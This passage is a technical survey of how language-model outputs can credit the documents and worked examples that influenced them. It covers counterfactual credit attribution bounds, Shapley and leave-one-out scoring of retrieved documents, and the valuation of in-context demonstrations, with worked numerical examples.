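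In this example the credit after *b* is unnecessary, because the next token would be *a* anyway. But a predictor that never gives unnecessary credit can still violate CCA. Suppose a model declines to answer 10% of the time, whatever documents it has. The rest of the time it gives the date in document A and credits A, and without A it would give a different date. Every answer that uses A credits it, so an author would have little reason to object. Yet all the uncredited texts are refusals, compared with only 10% without A. To satisfy CCA with δ = 0, the model would have to credit A even when it declines to answer.

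Cohen and Zhang also proved a general lower bound. If the predictor satisfies CCA with ε and δ = 0, and the system that generates whole texts satisfies it with ε′ and δ = 0, then for every text *y* that can appear without crediting the document,

$$\varepsilon' \ge \ln\left(\frac{\prod_j \Pr[\text{no credit at step } j \text{ of } y]}{\Pr[\text{no credit in the whole text}]}\right) - |y|\,\varepsilon$$

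Here |*y*| is the number of tokens in *y*. The numerator is the chance that no step of this particular text produces a credit, and the denominator is the same chance for texts in general. The bound is high when a text is much more likely than most to produce no credit. For *ab*, the numerator is 1 × 0.5 and the denominator is 0.05, which gives ln 10 again.

The bound rises as ε falls. Cohen and Zhang warn against concluding that better credit for each token leads to worse credit for the text, because changing ε means changing the predictor, which changes the other terms too.

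The same problem can affect a conversation, because each reply becomes part of the next prompt. The two tokens in the example could be two replies. Near access-freeness also fails over repeated use. Cohen proved that a user can extract a training text word for word with a fixed series of prompts, even though the model satisfies the definition on each prompt.

### Adding credit to an existing model

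The other approach, which Cohen and Zhang call retrofitting, leaves the model unchanged and adds credit afterwards. A wrapper around the model takes the user's prompt, queries the model as often as it needs to, and returns a text with a credit set. The texts it returns must have exactly the same distribution as the model's own. The wrapper must also keep credit close to the minimum, since it could otherwise credit everything.

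How low can the minimum be? Let *R* be the probability that the system does not credit a certain document. Take any text that has probability *p* with the document and *q* without it. If δ = 0, CCA requires this text to make up at least a fraction *e*^(−ε)*q* of the uncredited outputs, so the system has to produce it without credit with an overall probability of at least *R* × *e*^(−ε)*q*. But the system produces the text with probability *p* in total, and retrofitting can't change that. Therefore

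$$R \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\frac{p}{q}$$

This must hold for every possible text, so the limit depends on the text whose probability the document lowers by the largest factor. In the bridge example, document A lowers the probability of other answers from 0.50 to 0.05, a ratio of 0.1. With ε = 0, the system must therefore credit A at least 90% of the time, as in the earlier calculation. For document B the ratio is 0.05/0.12, or 0.42, so the system must credit B at least 58% of the time, even though B raises the probability of "1931" only from 0.88 to 0.95. With ε = 0.5, these minimums fall to 84% for A and 31% for B.

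The amount of credit depends on a text that the system hardly ever writes, not on how much the document helped the answer that the user received.

### Credit for a document that almost never matters

Cohen and Zhang constructed an extreme case of this. Their model writes a string of random binary digits, each equally likely to be 0 or 1. The document makes the final digit more likely to be 1 if the preceding digits exactly match a hidden string, and otherwise has no effect.

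Suppose the hidden string has 20 digits, and the document lowers the probability that the final digit after it is 0 from 50% to 25%. Starting from an empty prompt, the model writes the hidden string about once in a million attempts, and the document changes the final digit in only a quarter of those cases. It alters about one text in four million, so nobody could notice its absence in normal use.

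When ε = 0, the formula still requires the system to credit the document in at least half of all its outputs, and nearly all of those outputs are texts that the document could not have affected. This is because the hidden string followed by 0 is half as likely with the document as without it, so *R* can be at most 0.5.

This happens because this one rare text has become too rare among the uncredited outputs. The wrapper can't make the model write it more often, so it can only shrink the rest of the uncredited group by crediting the document for half of the ordinary texts. The rare text then makes up the same fraction of the uncredited outputs as it would without the document.

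A larger ε doesn't remove the problem in general, because one can bias the final digit more heavily to compensate. For any finite ε, Cohen and Zhang can construct a model in which the document's total effect is as small as they like and the required credit is as close to 100% as they like. They write that this makes them question whether CCA is an appropriate definition of credit.

The example is a strong argument against setting δ to zero, but a less clear one against CCA. With δ = 0, a drop in probability from one in two million to one in four million counts the same as a drop from 50% to 25%. This makes sense for privacy, where a rare output might reveal that someone's medical record was in the database. It is less clear what an author gains from being credited in half of a system's outputs because of one possible output that nobody will ever see.

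### Why retrofitting can take so many queries

The hidden string also explains why retrofitting can be slow. Cohen and Zhang assume that the wrapper has only black-box access, meaning it can sample a random next token from the model or get the probability of a particular one, but can't look inside. The model behaves identically with and without the document except immediately after the hidden string, so a wrong guess gives no hint about the right string. With 20 binary digits there are about a million strings to try, and each additional digit doubles the number.

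A wrapper that gave the right amount of credit would reveal whether a partial guess at the hidden string is correct, which the lock does not reveal. If the prompt is the beginning of the hidden string, the wrapper has to credit the document with some fixed probability, such as one half. If the prompt contains a wrong digit, the document can no longer have any effect and needs no credit. Someone could therefore find the string one digit at a time by running the wrapper several times with 0 and several times with 1 as the next digit, then keeping the digit that led to credits. For a string of ℓ digits, this takes on the order of ℓ log ℓ runs.

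If each run needed only a few queries to the original model, this search would open the lock quickly, which is impossible. Some runs must therefore take at least on the order of 2^ℓ/(ℓ log ℓ) queries, which for 100 digits is more than 10²⁷, ignoring constant factors. Cohen and Zhang proved that this remains true even if the wrapper's probability of credit differs from the ideal by any fixed amount less than one half.

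This worst-case result shows that no wrapper can work efficiently for every model. It doesn't establish how hard the problem is for the models people use, which nobody designed to hide a string. But part of the difficulty probably applies to these models too. Finding the minimum credit requires the smallest ratio *p*/*q* among all the texts the model could write, and sampling mostly produces the common ones. The bridge calculation was easy only because it grouped all the other answers together.

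### Possible ways around the barriers

The most obvious remedy is to allow δ to be greater than zero. Cohen and Zhang proved their retrofitting result only for δ = 0 and ask whether relaxing this would help. It clearly does in the 20-digit example. With δ at one in a thousand, the system doesn't have to credit the document unless the prompt already contains at least the first 13 digits of the hidden string, at which point the document has a noticeable effect. But the same δ would also let a system copy a document word for word, without credit, in one of every thousand uncredited answers. A positive δ also doesn't fix token-by-token credit, which can still fail in the example with *a* and *b* for any δ below 1.

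A wrapper might also be allowed to change the texts slightly. In the 20-digit example, a system that ignored the document would alter only one text in four million and would not need to give any credit. The permitted change has to be small, or the system could ignore every document and the problem would become trivial. Cohen and Zhang conjecture that retrofitting stays hard if the permitted change shrinks fast enough as the texts get longer.

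The barrier also might not apply if the wrapper could read the model's internals, because anyone who can see the hidden string knows exactly how much credit to give. Real models don't store their dependence on a document in such a readable form, and the paper also leaves open whether an efficient method exists for them.

The calculation behind the lower bound gives one extra condition on the predictor that would extend the guarantee for token-by-token credit to whole texts, at least when they have equal length and δ = 0. The chance of crediting a document at each step must not depend on what the model has written so far. No text is then more likely than another to go uncredited, and the ε of the whole text is at most the sum of the ε values for its tokens. In the example with *a* and *b*, the model would credit the document half the time after *b* instead of every time, and the uncredited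 texts would be *ab* and *ba* in a ratio of one to nine, just as they are without the document. In practice the condition looks too restrictive, because a model that credits document A when it writes a date would have to credit A just as often at the same position in an answer that doesn't use A.

Cohen and Zhang presented their results at ICML, a leading machine-learning conference, in 2026. As of early December, nobody appears to have published a direct reply, so these questions remain open.

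*Did the Model Use That?* pursues a similar aim without a formal guarantee. It introduces CREDIT, a method that trains a model to end each answer by naming the supplied information it relied on. For each item of information, CREDIT generates four more answers without it. It labels the item as influential if the original answer matches what the item suggested and at most one of the four new answers does, and as not influential if three or four do. It then trains the model on its own responses, changing only the final line to agree with the label. For the open model Qwen3-8B, this raised balanced accuracy from 0.49 to 0.86, where guessing scores 0.50, though the trained model was still wrong in about one case in six.

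CREDIT is applied to each answer separately, so it avoids the odd result of requiring a system to credit a document for texts the document had no effect on. But it doesn't handle partial influence well. Without document A, the bridge model would still answer "1931" about half the time, so the most likely result is that two of the four new answers match. CREDIT treats that case as undecided and excludes it from training and testing, whereas under CCA the system must credit A in about 90% of its answers.

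## Crediting worked examples in a prompt

A document usually gets credit for information that appears in the answer, but a worked example, which researchers call a demonstration, can influence every answer even when none of its text appears in them. Suppose a museum uses a language model to sort visitors' comments, and its system prompt contains three examples.

| Example | Comment | Label |
|---|---|---|
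| X | The guides were wonderful. | praise |
| Y | We queued for an hour. | complaint |
| Z | The lockers were broken. | complaint |

A visitor writes "The café had run out of food", and the model answers "complaint". No example mentions the café, so it would make no sense to cite one as support for the answer. But without the examples, the model might have replied with an apology or the word "negative", which the museum's software wouldn't recognise. Credit for examples therefore has to depend on how they affected the answer or how useful they were.

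### Labels, format and content

Much of an example's effect may have little to do with what its author wrote. In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) gave six language models, including GPT-3, prompts with 16 examples, then replaced the labels with random ones. Across 26 datasets, scores mostly fell by no more than five points. But replacing the example texts with unrelated sentences often lowered scores by 3 to 16 points, and replacing the labels with random English words lowered them by 5 to 16 when the model had to generate the label itself. The examples seemed to help mainly by showing the kind of input text and the set of possible labels.

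Long, Wu and colleagues (2024) measured this more directly in *Does In-Context Learning Really Learn?*. They ran four models on nine classification datasets with and without five random examples. Most of the improvement came from correcting answers that had been outside the permitted labels or in a wording the scoring software didn't recognise. The rest came from the models switching between permitted labels, and on every dataset the examples made at least one model worse at choosing between them. An instruction that listed the permitted labels worked about as well as the examples, so an example's value depends partly on how good the instructions already are.

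Later work has qualified the finding about random labels. *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning* (2023) found that models do use the labels and can learn new tasks from them, though what they learned in training still affects their answers. *When Demonstrations Fail* (2026) tested models that process audio. Shuffling the labels didn't affect how well the models followed the output format, but it made their speech transcription noticeably worse.

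Labels matter most when they are all the same. In *In-Context Fixation*, Liu (2026) gave six small models eight examples that were all labeled "cat" and asked them to classify descriptions of dogs. Accuracy was 12% or less, compared with 51 to 86% when the labels were balanced. One of the models, Qwen3-8B, got none right with eight cat examples, but 42% right with seven cat examples and one dog example. The dog example therefore raised accuracy by 42 points, probably mostly because of its label. These models were not trained to follow instructions, and the effect was weaker in a model that was.

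The best label for an example also varies by model. *How Many Examples, and Which Ones?* (2026) gave five models a single example of judging whether one text follows from another. An example in which it did follow produced the best results in 11 of 15 combinations of model and dataset, but never for Mistral.

Examples may contribute less to strong models on familiar tasks than on unfamiliar ones. *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (2025) found that worked examples mainly aligned the answer format, and that recent models usually did as well or better without them. In *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs* (2026), models had to track positions on a graph they had never seen. Even GPT-6.1-Terra benefited substantially from examples, exceeding 80% accuracy with 32 of them when it had to answer without reasoning first.

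### How order changes the scores

Suppose the museum tests its prompt on comments that are half praise and half complaints. With instructions alone, the model gets 60% right. If every example in the prompt has the same label, the model repeats that label for every comment and gets 50% right. The table shows the accuracy for each ordered pair of examples and for each order of all three.

| Two examples | Accuracy | Three examples | Accuracy |
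|---|---|---|---|
| X, Y | 76% | X, Y, Z | 80% |
| X, Z | 78% | X, Z, Y | 82% |
| Y, X | 84% | Y, X, Z | 84% |
| Z, X | 80% | Z, X, Y | 84% |
| Y, Z | 50% | Y, Z, X | 88% |
| Z, Y | 50% | Z, Y, X | 86% |

A leave-one-out score for accuracy compares a three-example prompt with the same prompt after one example is removed. The same method can score a single answer. Suppose that with the examples in the order X, Y, Z, the model labels the café comment "complaint" with a probability of 0.90. The probability is 0.99 without X, 0.84 without Y and 0.75 without Z. In the order Y, Z, X, it is 0.80 with all three examples, 0.99 without X, 0.70 without Y and 0.72 without Z.

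| Leave-one-out score | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy in points, order X, Y, Z | 30 | 2 | 4 |
| Accuracy in points, order Y, Z, X | 38 | 8 | 4 |
| Café answer (log-probability), order X, Y, Z | −0.10 | 0.07 | 0.18 |
| Café answer (log-probability), order Y, Z, X | −0.21 | 0.13 | 0.11 |

Moving X to the end moves Y above Z, both in value for accuracy and in credit for the café answer. X is by far the most valuable example in the prompt because it stops the model from calling everything a complaint. But it made the café answer slightly less likely, even though that answer was correct. An example's value over a test set and its credit for one output can therefore have opposite signs.

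Order has a similar effect in real prompts. *Order Matters* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested ten sets of examples in ten orders each. The standard deviation in accuracy averaged 2.0 points when the same examples were reordered and 2.3 points when they were replaced with others. For GPT-5-nano, order mattered slightly more than the choice of examples. The best order for one mathematics dataset did no better on another than a random order did on average.

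There also seems to be no simple rule about which position has the most influence. In the 2023 paper on label relationships, models favoured labels close to the question. In *DETAIL* (2024), however, a mislabelled example did less harm at the beginning or end of the prompt than in the middle.

### Average accuracy with and without an example

Chang and Jia (2022), in *Data Curation Alone Can Stabilize In-context Learning*, scored examples by testing them in many different prompts. Their measure, CondAcc, is the average accuracy of the prompts that contain example *i*:

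$$\mathrm{CondAcc}(i) = \mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{accuracy}(P) \mid i \in P\big]$$

*P* is a prompt made of *K* examples drawn at random, in random order, from a pool of *N*. If *A* is the average accuracy of all such prompts, the difference between prompts with the example and prompts without it is

$$\text{with} - \text{without} = \frac{N}{N-K}\,\big(\mathrm{CondAcc}(i) - A\big)$$

The two measures therefore always rank examples in the same order. For the museum's pool of three with two examples per prompt, CondAcc is 79.5 for X, 65 for Y and 64.5 for Z, and *A* is 69.7. The differences are 29.5, −14 and −15.5.

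Y and Z have negative scores even though removing either from the three-example prompt would lower its accuracy. This is because the number of examples is fixed, so including Y often means excluding X. For the same reason, the differences always add up to zero across the pool. They can help a developer choose examples, but they can't serve as shares of a payment.

Chang and Jia used a pool of about 1,000 examples for each of five classification tasks, with three or four examples per prompt. They kept the 20 with the best scores, balanced across the labels, and drew new prompts from those. Accuracy was 7.7 points higher than with prompts drawn from the whole pool, averaged over the tasks and two models (GPT-J-6B and OPT-13B). The longest case took more than 500 hours on a graphics processor.

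They also ran the method on a pool that included examples with wrong labels. For one set of yes-or-no questions, about half of the 20 examples it selected were mislabeled, and correcting those labels lowered accuracy by 1.9 points on GPT-J and 0.4 on OPT. A high score is therefore evidence that an example helped the model, but not that its label is correct.

CondAcc averages over positions. Chang and Jia's other method, based on datamodels, gives each example a separate weight *w* for each position *j* in the prompt:

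$$\text{margin} \approx b + \sum_{j=1}^{K} w(\text{example at position } j,\ j)$$

The margin is how strongly the model favours the correct label over the best alternative, and *b* is a constant. The software fits the formula separately for each test question and adjusts for the pattern of labels in the prompt. On new combinations of examples, the predicted margins had average correlations of 0.84 to 0.96 with the actual margins.

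These weights come close to credit for a single output, because they measure how much an example in a given position affects a given question. Crediting the answer the model actually gave would require measuring the margin for that answer instead of the correct one. But Chang and Jia score each example by counting its positive weights, so an example that helps slightly on many questions scores higher than one that helps greatly on a few. Selecting examples by this score raised accuracy by 6.3 points.

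### Adding examples one at a time

*DemoShapley* (Xie, Luo and colleagues, 2024) estimates each example's Shapley value by sampling random orders of the examples, using accuracy on a test set as the utility. Unlike CondAcc, this method covers prompts of different lengths, including those with only the instructions.

When the examples are added in the order X, Y, Z, the museum's accuracy goes from 60% to 50%, then 76%, then 80%, so X subtracts 10 points, Y adds 26 and Z adds 4. Averaged over all six orders, X adds 19.7 points, Y 2.3 and Z 2.0. These add up to 24, which is the average gain from using all three examples. But each prompt has one particular order, and the gain is 20 points for X, Y, Z and 28 for Y, Z, X. A platform that wants to divide the value of the prompt it uses among the examples would have to keep their order fixed and vary only which ones are present.

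The published algorithm leaves changes below a threshold out of the average instead of counting them as zero, which also affects the scores. Even if it omitted only changes of exactly zero, Y would score 2.8 and Z 3.0, which reverses their ranking. The scores would no longer add up to the gain, and an example that rarely matters could score as highly as one that always does. A variant, Beta-DemoShapley, gives more weight to changes in short prompts, on the grounds that one more example matters less when there are already many.

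Xie and colleagues built prompts from the examples that DemoShapley and other methods scored highest. On a dataset of toxic comments, Llama 3 reached 86.7% accuracy with DemoShapley, 85.0% with CondAcc and 80.3% with leave-one-out. With prompts built from the lowest-scoring examples, accuracy was only 21.0%, 27.7% and 40.7%, respectively. DemoShapley scores were less useful for finding individual labeling errors. When 10 of 100 examples had wrong labels, the ten examples with the lowest DemoShapley scores for GPT-3.5 included three of the mislabeled examples on toxic comments and two on a dataset about incomes, compared with an average of one if the ten were picked at random.

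### Treating the prompt as training data

These methods need many runs of the model, whereas DETAIL needs one. It assumes that a model learns from the examples in its prompt roughly as if it were fitting a small regression to them. The software records the model's internal state just before each label and fits a ridge regression, a linear formula with a penalty on large coefficients, that predicts the labels from those states. It can then apply influence functions, a standard method for estimating how a training example affects a fitted model:

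$$\mathrm{influence}(i, q) = \nabla L(q)^{\top} H^{-1} \nabla L(i)$$

*L* is the regression's error on the question *q* or the example *i*, and ∇*L* is the direction in which a change to the coefficients would increase that error most. The matrix *H* describes how sharply the total error over all the examples curves. A positive influence means that giving the example more weight would reduce the error on this question. The score is therefore specific to one question, although the published tests use the question's correct answer, not the one the model gave.

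Replacing *q* with the example itself gives the example's self-influence. Self-influence tends to be high when the other examples don't support the example's label, so it can flag mistakes. Using it to reorder 20 examples raised the accuracy of Vicuna-7B, an open model, by 1.4 to 3.0 points.

In another test, the researchers computed influence scores with Vicuna-7B and removed the ten lowest-scoring of 20 examples from prompts for GPT-3.5, whose internals they couldn't access. Accuracy was on average 17.9 points higher than after removing ten at random. But the main experiments replaced the labels with meaningless letters, which forced the model to learn from the examples. The regression is most likely to be a good description in that setting, but many real prompts use ordinary words that the model already understands.

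*TICDA* (Benihaddadene, Bhan and colleagues, 2026) compared such scores with exact leave-one-out scores on 38 datasets. The models tested make predictions from tables of data, so the results apply to language models only by analogy. DemoShapley's rankings correlated with leave-one-out at 0.91 on one model and 0.65 on another, while DETAIL's correlations were slightly negative on both. DETAIL was designed for prompts with few examples, whereas these tables supplied up to 4,096. The paper's own method, also called TICDA, uses a regression too and reached correlations of 0.79 and 0.67. It assumes that removing one example barely changes how the model represents the others, which is reasonable for thousands of rows but not for a prompt with three examples.

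### Similar examples and useful examples

Crediting examples by their similarity to the question would be much easier. In November 2026, Li, Zhao and colleagues tested this in *Similar Is Not Useful* with a model that controls a simulated robot arm. The model looks up recorded demonstrations of a task, such as putting a wine bottle on a rack, and uses the most similar frames as context.

Each task had 20 demonstrations. The researchers drew 60 random sets of five, let the robot attempt the task ten times with each set, and fitted a regression to estimate how much each demonstration contributed to success. They then used new starting positions to test different ways of choosing five demonstrations, with 760 attempts over 19 tasks.

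| How the five were chosen | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Highest estimated usefulness | 66.4% |
| Most similar to the starting scene | 55.7% |
| At random | 55.5% |
| Lowest estimated usefulness | 43.8% |

Choosing demonstrations by similarity worked no better than chance. Similarity could often be used to identify demonstrations of the right task when the scenes looked different, but not to tell which of them would help. Choosing by usefulness no longer had an advantage with sets of ten demonstrations.

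The scores were also much more reliable for groups than for individual demonstrations. When the researchers estimated each demonstration's usefulness separately from two halves of the data, the two rankings had a correlation of only 0.14. The top five demonstrations still outperformed the bottom five by 22.6 points, but the researchers could not show that the one ranked third deserved more credit than the one ranked tenth.

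Results for text depend on whether the examples change with each question. Long and colleagues found that retrieving similar examples for each question improved the models' judgement, partly because the models tended to copy the labels of those examples. But in DETAIL's tests on four text datasets, where one prompt was used for many questions, as a system prompt is, choosing examples by similarity worked about as well as choosing them at random.

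### An example used millions of times

The operator can tell the person who wrote example X how much it affects accuracy on average by running the museum's current prompt with and without X on a sample of real comments. Suppose removing an example changes whether the answer is right for 10% of comments. With 1,000 comments, the estimated effect has a standard error of about one percentage point, so a benefit of two points is barely detectable. With 10,000 comments, the standard error falls to about 0.3 points. This method tests X in the prompt the museum uses, with the examples in their current order, whereas CondAcc and DemoShapley average over prompts that nobody has deployed.

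The estimate may no longer be valid after the museum changes its model. Chang and Jia scored the same examples on GPT-J and OPT-13B, and the correlation between the two models' scores ranged from −0.03 to 0.46, depending on the task.

An average also can't show which answers an example improved. An average gain of two percentage points means 20,000 more correct answers per million, but the example might have corrected 60,000 answers and made 40,000 others wrong. Identifying those answers requires scoring each one separately. Yes-or-no credit doesn't show whether an example improved an answer. Exact counterfactual credit attribution would require the museum to credit X in at least 9% of its answers to the café comment, even though X made the correct answer less likely.

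None of these scores can separate what the contributor wrote from the role the example plays in the prompt. The museum loses 30 points if it deletes X, but a staff member could write another example of praise in a few seconds, and the prompt might work just as well. To measure how much X's specific text matters, the operator would have to replace X with other examples that have the same label and format. The research on labels suggests that the difference would often be small, at least for simple classification.

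## How the methods compare when documents overlap or depend on one another

Documents retrieved for the same question often repeat one another. One step of Randl and colleagues' Shapley calculation assumes that they don't, which the researchers admit is unrealistic. Other questions can only be answered by combining facts from two documents. The ways of assigning credit differ most in these cases, even when we know exactly what the model would write with each set of documents.

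### Three relationships between two documents

Suppose a full answer scores 1, half an answer scores 0.5, and no answer scores 0. Suppose also that the model answers whenever its documents allow it and never guesses.

Two documents are duplicates if, for example, the retriever returns the text of document A from two websites. They are complementary if the user asks when work on the Ostley Bridge began and when it opened, and each document gives one of the dates. They are jointly necessary if the user asks when the county's longest bridge opened, and one document identifies the Ostley Bridge as the longest while the other gives its opening date.

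| View of credit | Duplicates | Complementary | Jointly necessary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support for the answer | either supports it | each supports one part | only the pair supports it |
| Leave-one-out score | 0 each | 1/2 each | 1 each |
| Shapley value | 1/2 each | 1/2 each | 1/2 each |
| CCA with ε = δ = 0 | at least one credited | both credited | both credited |

If two documents are duplicates, removing one doesn't change the answer, so both get a leave-one-out score of zero. If the answer needs both documents, removing either one destroys it, so each gets the answer's full value, and a platform that paid these scores would pay twice what the answer is worth. Shapley values always sum to 1, the value of the answer, because they average each document's contribution over the two orders in which the documents can be added. The first duplicate added gets all the credit, as does the second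 of two jointly necessary documents, so each document averages half in both cases.

The result for CCA depends on a detail of the definition. Cohen and Zhang, like Livni and colleagues, compare the text and the credit set together, as one output. Call the duplicates 1 and 2, and let *t* be the correct answer. If the system has only document 2, it always writes *t*, which it would never write with no documents. No uncredited output could match that, so the system must always credit document 2 when it is alone. Now give it both documents. The outputs that don't credit document 1 must have the same distribution as the outputs of a system that never had it:

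$$A(\{1,2\}) \text{ given that } 1 \notin C \;=\; A(\{2\}) \;=\; (t, \{2\}) \text{ every time}$$

Every output that omits document 1 therefore credits document 2. By the same argument, every output that omits document 2 credits document 1, so the system can never omit both. If CCA compared only the texts, the system could omit both, because it writes *t* with or without document 1. CCA would then agree with leave-one-out.

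But CCA doesn't determine which duplicate gets the credit. The system may alternate, credit both, or always credit the first website and never the second. With ten copies, crediting one is still enough. A larger ε doesn't change this, but a positive δ allows the system to omit both duplicates in at most a fraction δ of the outputs that omit document 1.

When the documents are jointly necessary, the system writes *t* with both but never with only one, so it must always credit both. It must also credit both when the documents are complementary, because the answer would lack a date if either were missing.

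The Shapley values are identical in all three columns, so they don't show whether an operator could safely drop one of the documents. The values of the subsets do show this. For two documents, one can calculate an interaction,

$$U(\{1,2\}) - U(\{1\}) - U(\{2\}) + U(\varnothing)$$

which is −1 for the duplicates, 0 for the complementary documents and 1 for the jointly necessary ones. Nematov, Kalai and colleagues, in *Document Attribution in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, a set of workshop slides, suggest that measuring such interactions could be a way forward.

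### Tests on real questions

*Source Attribution in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Nematov, Kalai and colleagues, 2025) is the most direct comparison of these methods on retrieved documents. It tested Qwen, Mistral and Llama models with 3, 7 and 8 billion parameters on 100 questions each from BioASQ, a biomedical dataset, and Natural Questions, a set of real search queries. Each question came with ten documents: five that could contribute to the answer, four on the same topic that could not, and one that was irrelevant. The utility of a subset of documents was the log-probability, given that subset, of the answer the model had produced with all ten.

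Ten documents have 1,024 subsets, few enough to calculate exact Shapley values. The researchers checked how well other methods could reproduce these values from 32, 64 or 100 subsets. With 100, KernelSHAP and ContextCite both reached correlations above 0.95. Their Kendall rank correlations, which are based on how many pairs of documents two rankings put in the same order, were above 0.7 on BioASQ and 0.6 on Natural Questions. Most methods picked the same most important document as the exact calculation in roughly 80% of cases. Although ContextCite isn't designed to estimate Shapley values, its close agreement with them is useful to anyone who has only ContextCite scores. Leave-one-out and Beta Shapley, which samples some subset sizes more often than others, did worst.

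The next test removed several documents together. For each question, the researchers tried every set of *k* documents to find the one whose removal made the answer least likely, then counted how many documents in that set were among a method's *k* highest-scoring ones. The table shows averages over the three models, with the sampling methods using 100 evaluations. TMC-Shapley samples orders of the documents and stops before the end of each one.

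| Method | Natural Questions, *k* = 2 | Natural Questions, *k* = 5 | BioASQ, *k* = 2 | BioASQ, *k* = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact Shapley | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.81 | 0.80 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.78 | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.80 |
| ContextCite | 0.79 | 0.74 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| TMC-Shapley | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.75 |
| Beta Shapley | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 |
| Leave-one-out | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.74 | 0.67 |
| Random choice | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.50 |

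Leave-one-out was only slightly better than chance on Natural Questions for sets of five, as one would expect if many of the documents overlapped.

Exact Shapley values missed about a fifth of the documents whose removal did the most damage, which Nematov and colleagues attribute to relationships between documents. This can happen even when the values are correct. Suppose two documents are worth 10 together and nothing alone, while a third always adds 4. The Shapley values are 5, 5 and 4. Removing the two highest-scoring documents lowers the total by 10, but removing one of them and the third lowers it by 14. The Shapley axioms define a fair way to divide the total, but they don't require the highest-scoring documents to be the set whose removal does the most damage.

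### Tests on fictional documents

To test these relationships separately, the researchers wrote questions about invented places and people, so the models could answer them only from the documents. There were 20 sets of documents for each of three relationships: near-duplicates, complementary documents, and linked documents that the models had to combine. The researchers used chatbots to help write them and checked them by hand. Each set had two useful documents followed by eight useless ones. The models answered every question twice, with the order of the two useful documents reversed the second time.

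In one example, both useful documents described the traditional greeting in Blimpton, where people touch elbows and say "Flurp be with you". Whichever document came first scored higher, and this pattern held across the sets of near-duplicates.

Order seems to have mattered in this experiment because it affected which wording the model copied. The answer used the first document's phrase, whether that was "touching elbows" or "the elbow-touch greeting". The utility was the probability of that exact answer, so the document whose wording the model had copied scored higher. If the two documents had been identical, their scores would have been equal, because they were next to each other and deleting either would have left the same prompt.

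The methods identified both documents in the complementary cases. However, the published example is a weak test because the question is which two functions a magical loom performs, and the printed answer confirms that there are two without naming them.

One question that relied on linked documents asked for the salary of the most popular actor on the planet Aethelon. One document identified the actor as Lyra Vael, and the other gave Lyra Vael's salary. The model needed both, but every method scored the document with the salary much higher, even when the two were swapped. The salary-type document also scored higher on average for all three models.

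The wording of the answer probably explains much of this result too. The answer repeated the phrase "commands a salary of approximately 50 million Credits per major project" from the second document. A model with only that document could guess that Lyra Vael was the actor in question and produce most of the same words. Suppose the log-probability of the answer rises by 1 with only the linking document, by 6 with only the salary document and by 10 with both. The Shapley values are then 2.5 for the linking document and 7.5 for the salary document, even though the two are equally necessary to justify the answer.

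### Disagreements about fairness and errors of measurement

More computation would improve some of these results but not others. The methods give different results even though the subset values in the table of relationships are known exactly. Whether each duplicate deserves half the credit or none is a question about fairness, so an operator has to decide what the credit is for and choose a method accordingly.

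When an approximation differs from the exact Shapley value, the difference is a measurement error that usually shrinks with more samples, as it did for KernelSHAP and ContextCite. Linking documents get low scores for a different reason. Even correctly calculated exact Shapley values are low for them, because the utility measures the wrong thing. If the judge gave 1 to an answer with a justified salary and 0 to any other answer, the two documents would be interchangeable in the calculation and each would get half the credit. MaxShapley could also give each document half if the answer both identified the actor and stated her salary, since these would be separate key points. If the answer stated only the salary, the linking document might support no key point and get no credit.

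Nematov and colleagues write that the Shapley axioms generally fail in this setting because the documents' effects don't add up. This seems to be a mistake, because the additivity axiom applies to sums of utilities and doesn't require two documents together to be worth the sum of their separate values. Shapley values satisfy all four axioms for any utility, so the unequal scores for the actor and the salary don't show that the division rule has failed.

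The order of the sources can also affect the judge. Patel and colleagues tested MaxShapley with Claude 3.5 Haiku on 30 questions that each had exactly two relevant sources. Agreement with human annotators, measured by the Jaccard index, was 0.12 higher when the relevant sources came first than when the order was random. They shuffle the sources before each call to the model so that no source always has the best position. A search product that always puts the highest-ranked document first would consistently favour that document's wording.

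### Does a second source deserve credit?

A second source can be valuable even if it doesn't change the answer. According to Patel and colleagues, it can increase confidence, confirm a contested claim, and protect against relying on one fragile source. If two newspapers each get an opening date wrong one time in ten, and their errors are independent, both will be wrong only one time in a hundred. If the second newspaper copied the first, both will be wrong one time in ten, so the reader gains nothing from the second.

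None of the standard calculations distinguishes a document that independently confirms another from one that copies it. Leave-one-out can give an independent confirmation a score of zero, as if it added nothing, while the Shapley value gives a confirmation and a copy the same half of the credit. CCA allows the system to ignore either. The utility function has to account for the difference, for example by measuring how confident a careful reader should be in the answer. A second source would then add value only if it were independent.

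The version of MaxShapley that rewards confirmation is a simpler approach. If *h* sources support a key point completely, each receives

$$\frac{1 + \lambda(h-1)}{h}$$

With λ = 0.5, each additional source adds half the value of the first, so five copies of a news agency report would be worth three times as much as one. Patel and colleagues suggest removing duplicates, grouping related sources or capping the total. These remedies depend on working out where each source got its information, which is harder than detecting similar text because two reporters can describe the same press release in completely different words.

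Doron-Arad and Mossel (2026), in *It Pays to Brag?*, ask whether a source deserves credit if it could have been used but wasn't. Their example is a famous infinite sum that Euler derived in 1735 with Newton's identities, and that someone later proved with the Pythagorean theorem. Should Pythagoras share the credit for Euler's proof because his theorem can also be used to prove the result?

They prove that credit must depend only on the route actually taken if the rule for dividing it meets two conditions. The shares must add up to the value of the work, with none of them negative, and considering overlapping contributions together must not create extra credit. Under any such rule, including the Shapley value, a page in the database that would have given the same answer gets nothing if the system didn't use it.

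This creates a bad incentive if the creator of a work can choose how to make it. Suppose the creator can produce a poor version alone, worth 0.01, or a version worth 1 that rests entirely on someone else's work. If people get nothing for a version they contributed nothing to, the creator earns 0.01 for the poor version and zero for the good one. An operator that earned credit for its own text could similarly prefer that text to a publisher's better article.

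Doron-Arad and Mossel avoid this by dropping the condition on overlapping contributions. One of their rules divides the value equally among everyone who could have contributed by any route, so the creator earns most by choosing the most valuable version. But under that rule, Pythagoras would get as much as Newton for a proof that didn't use the Pythagorean theorem. Doron-Arad and Mossel's theorem also allows rewards for confirmation. It takes the value of each set of contributions as given, so a platform can still assign more value to an answer with two independent sources.

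### Copying a document

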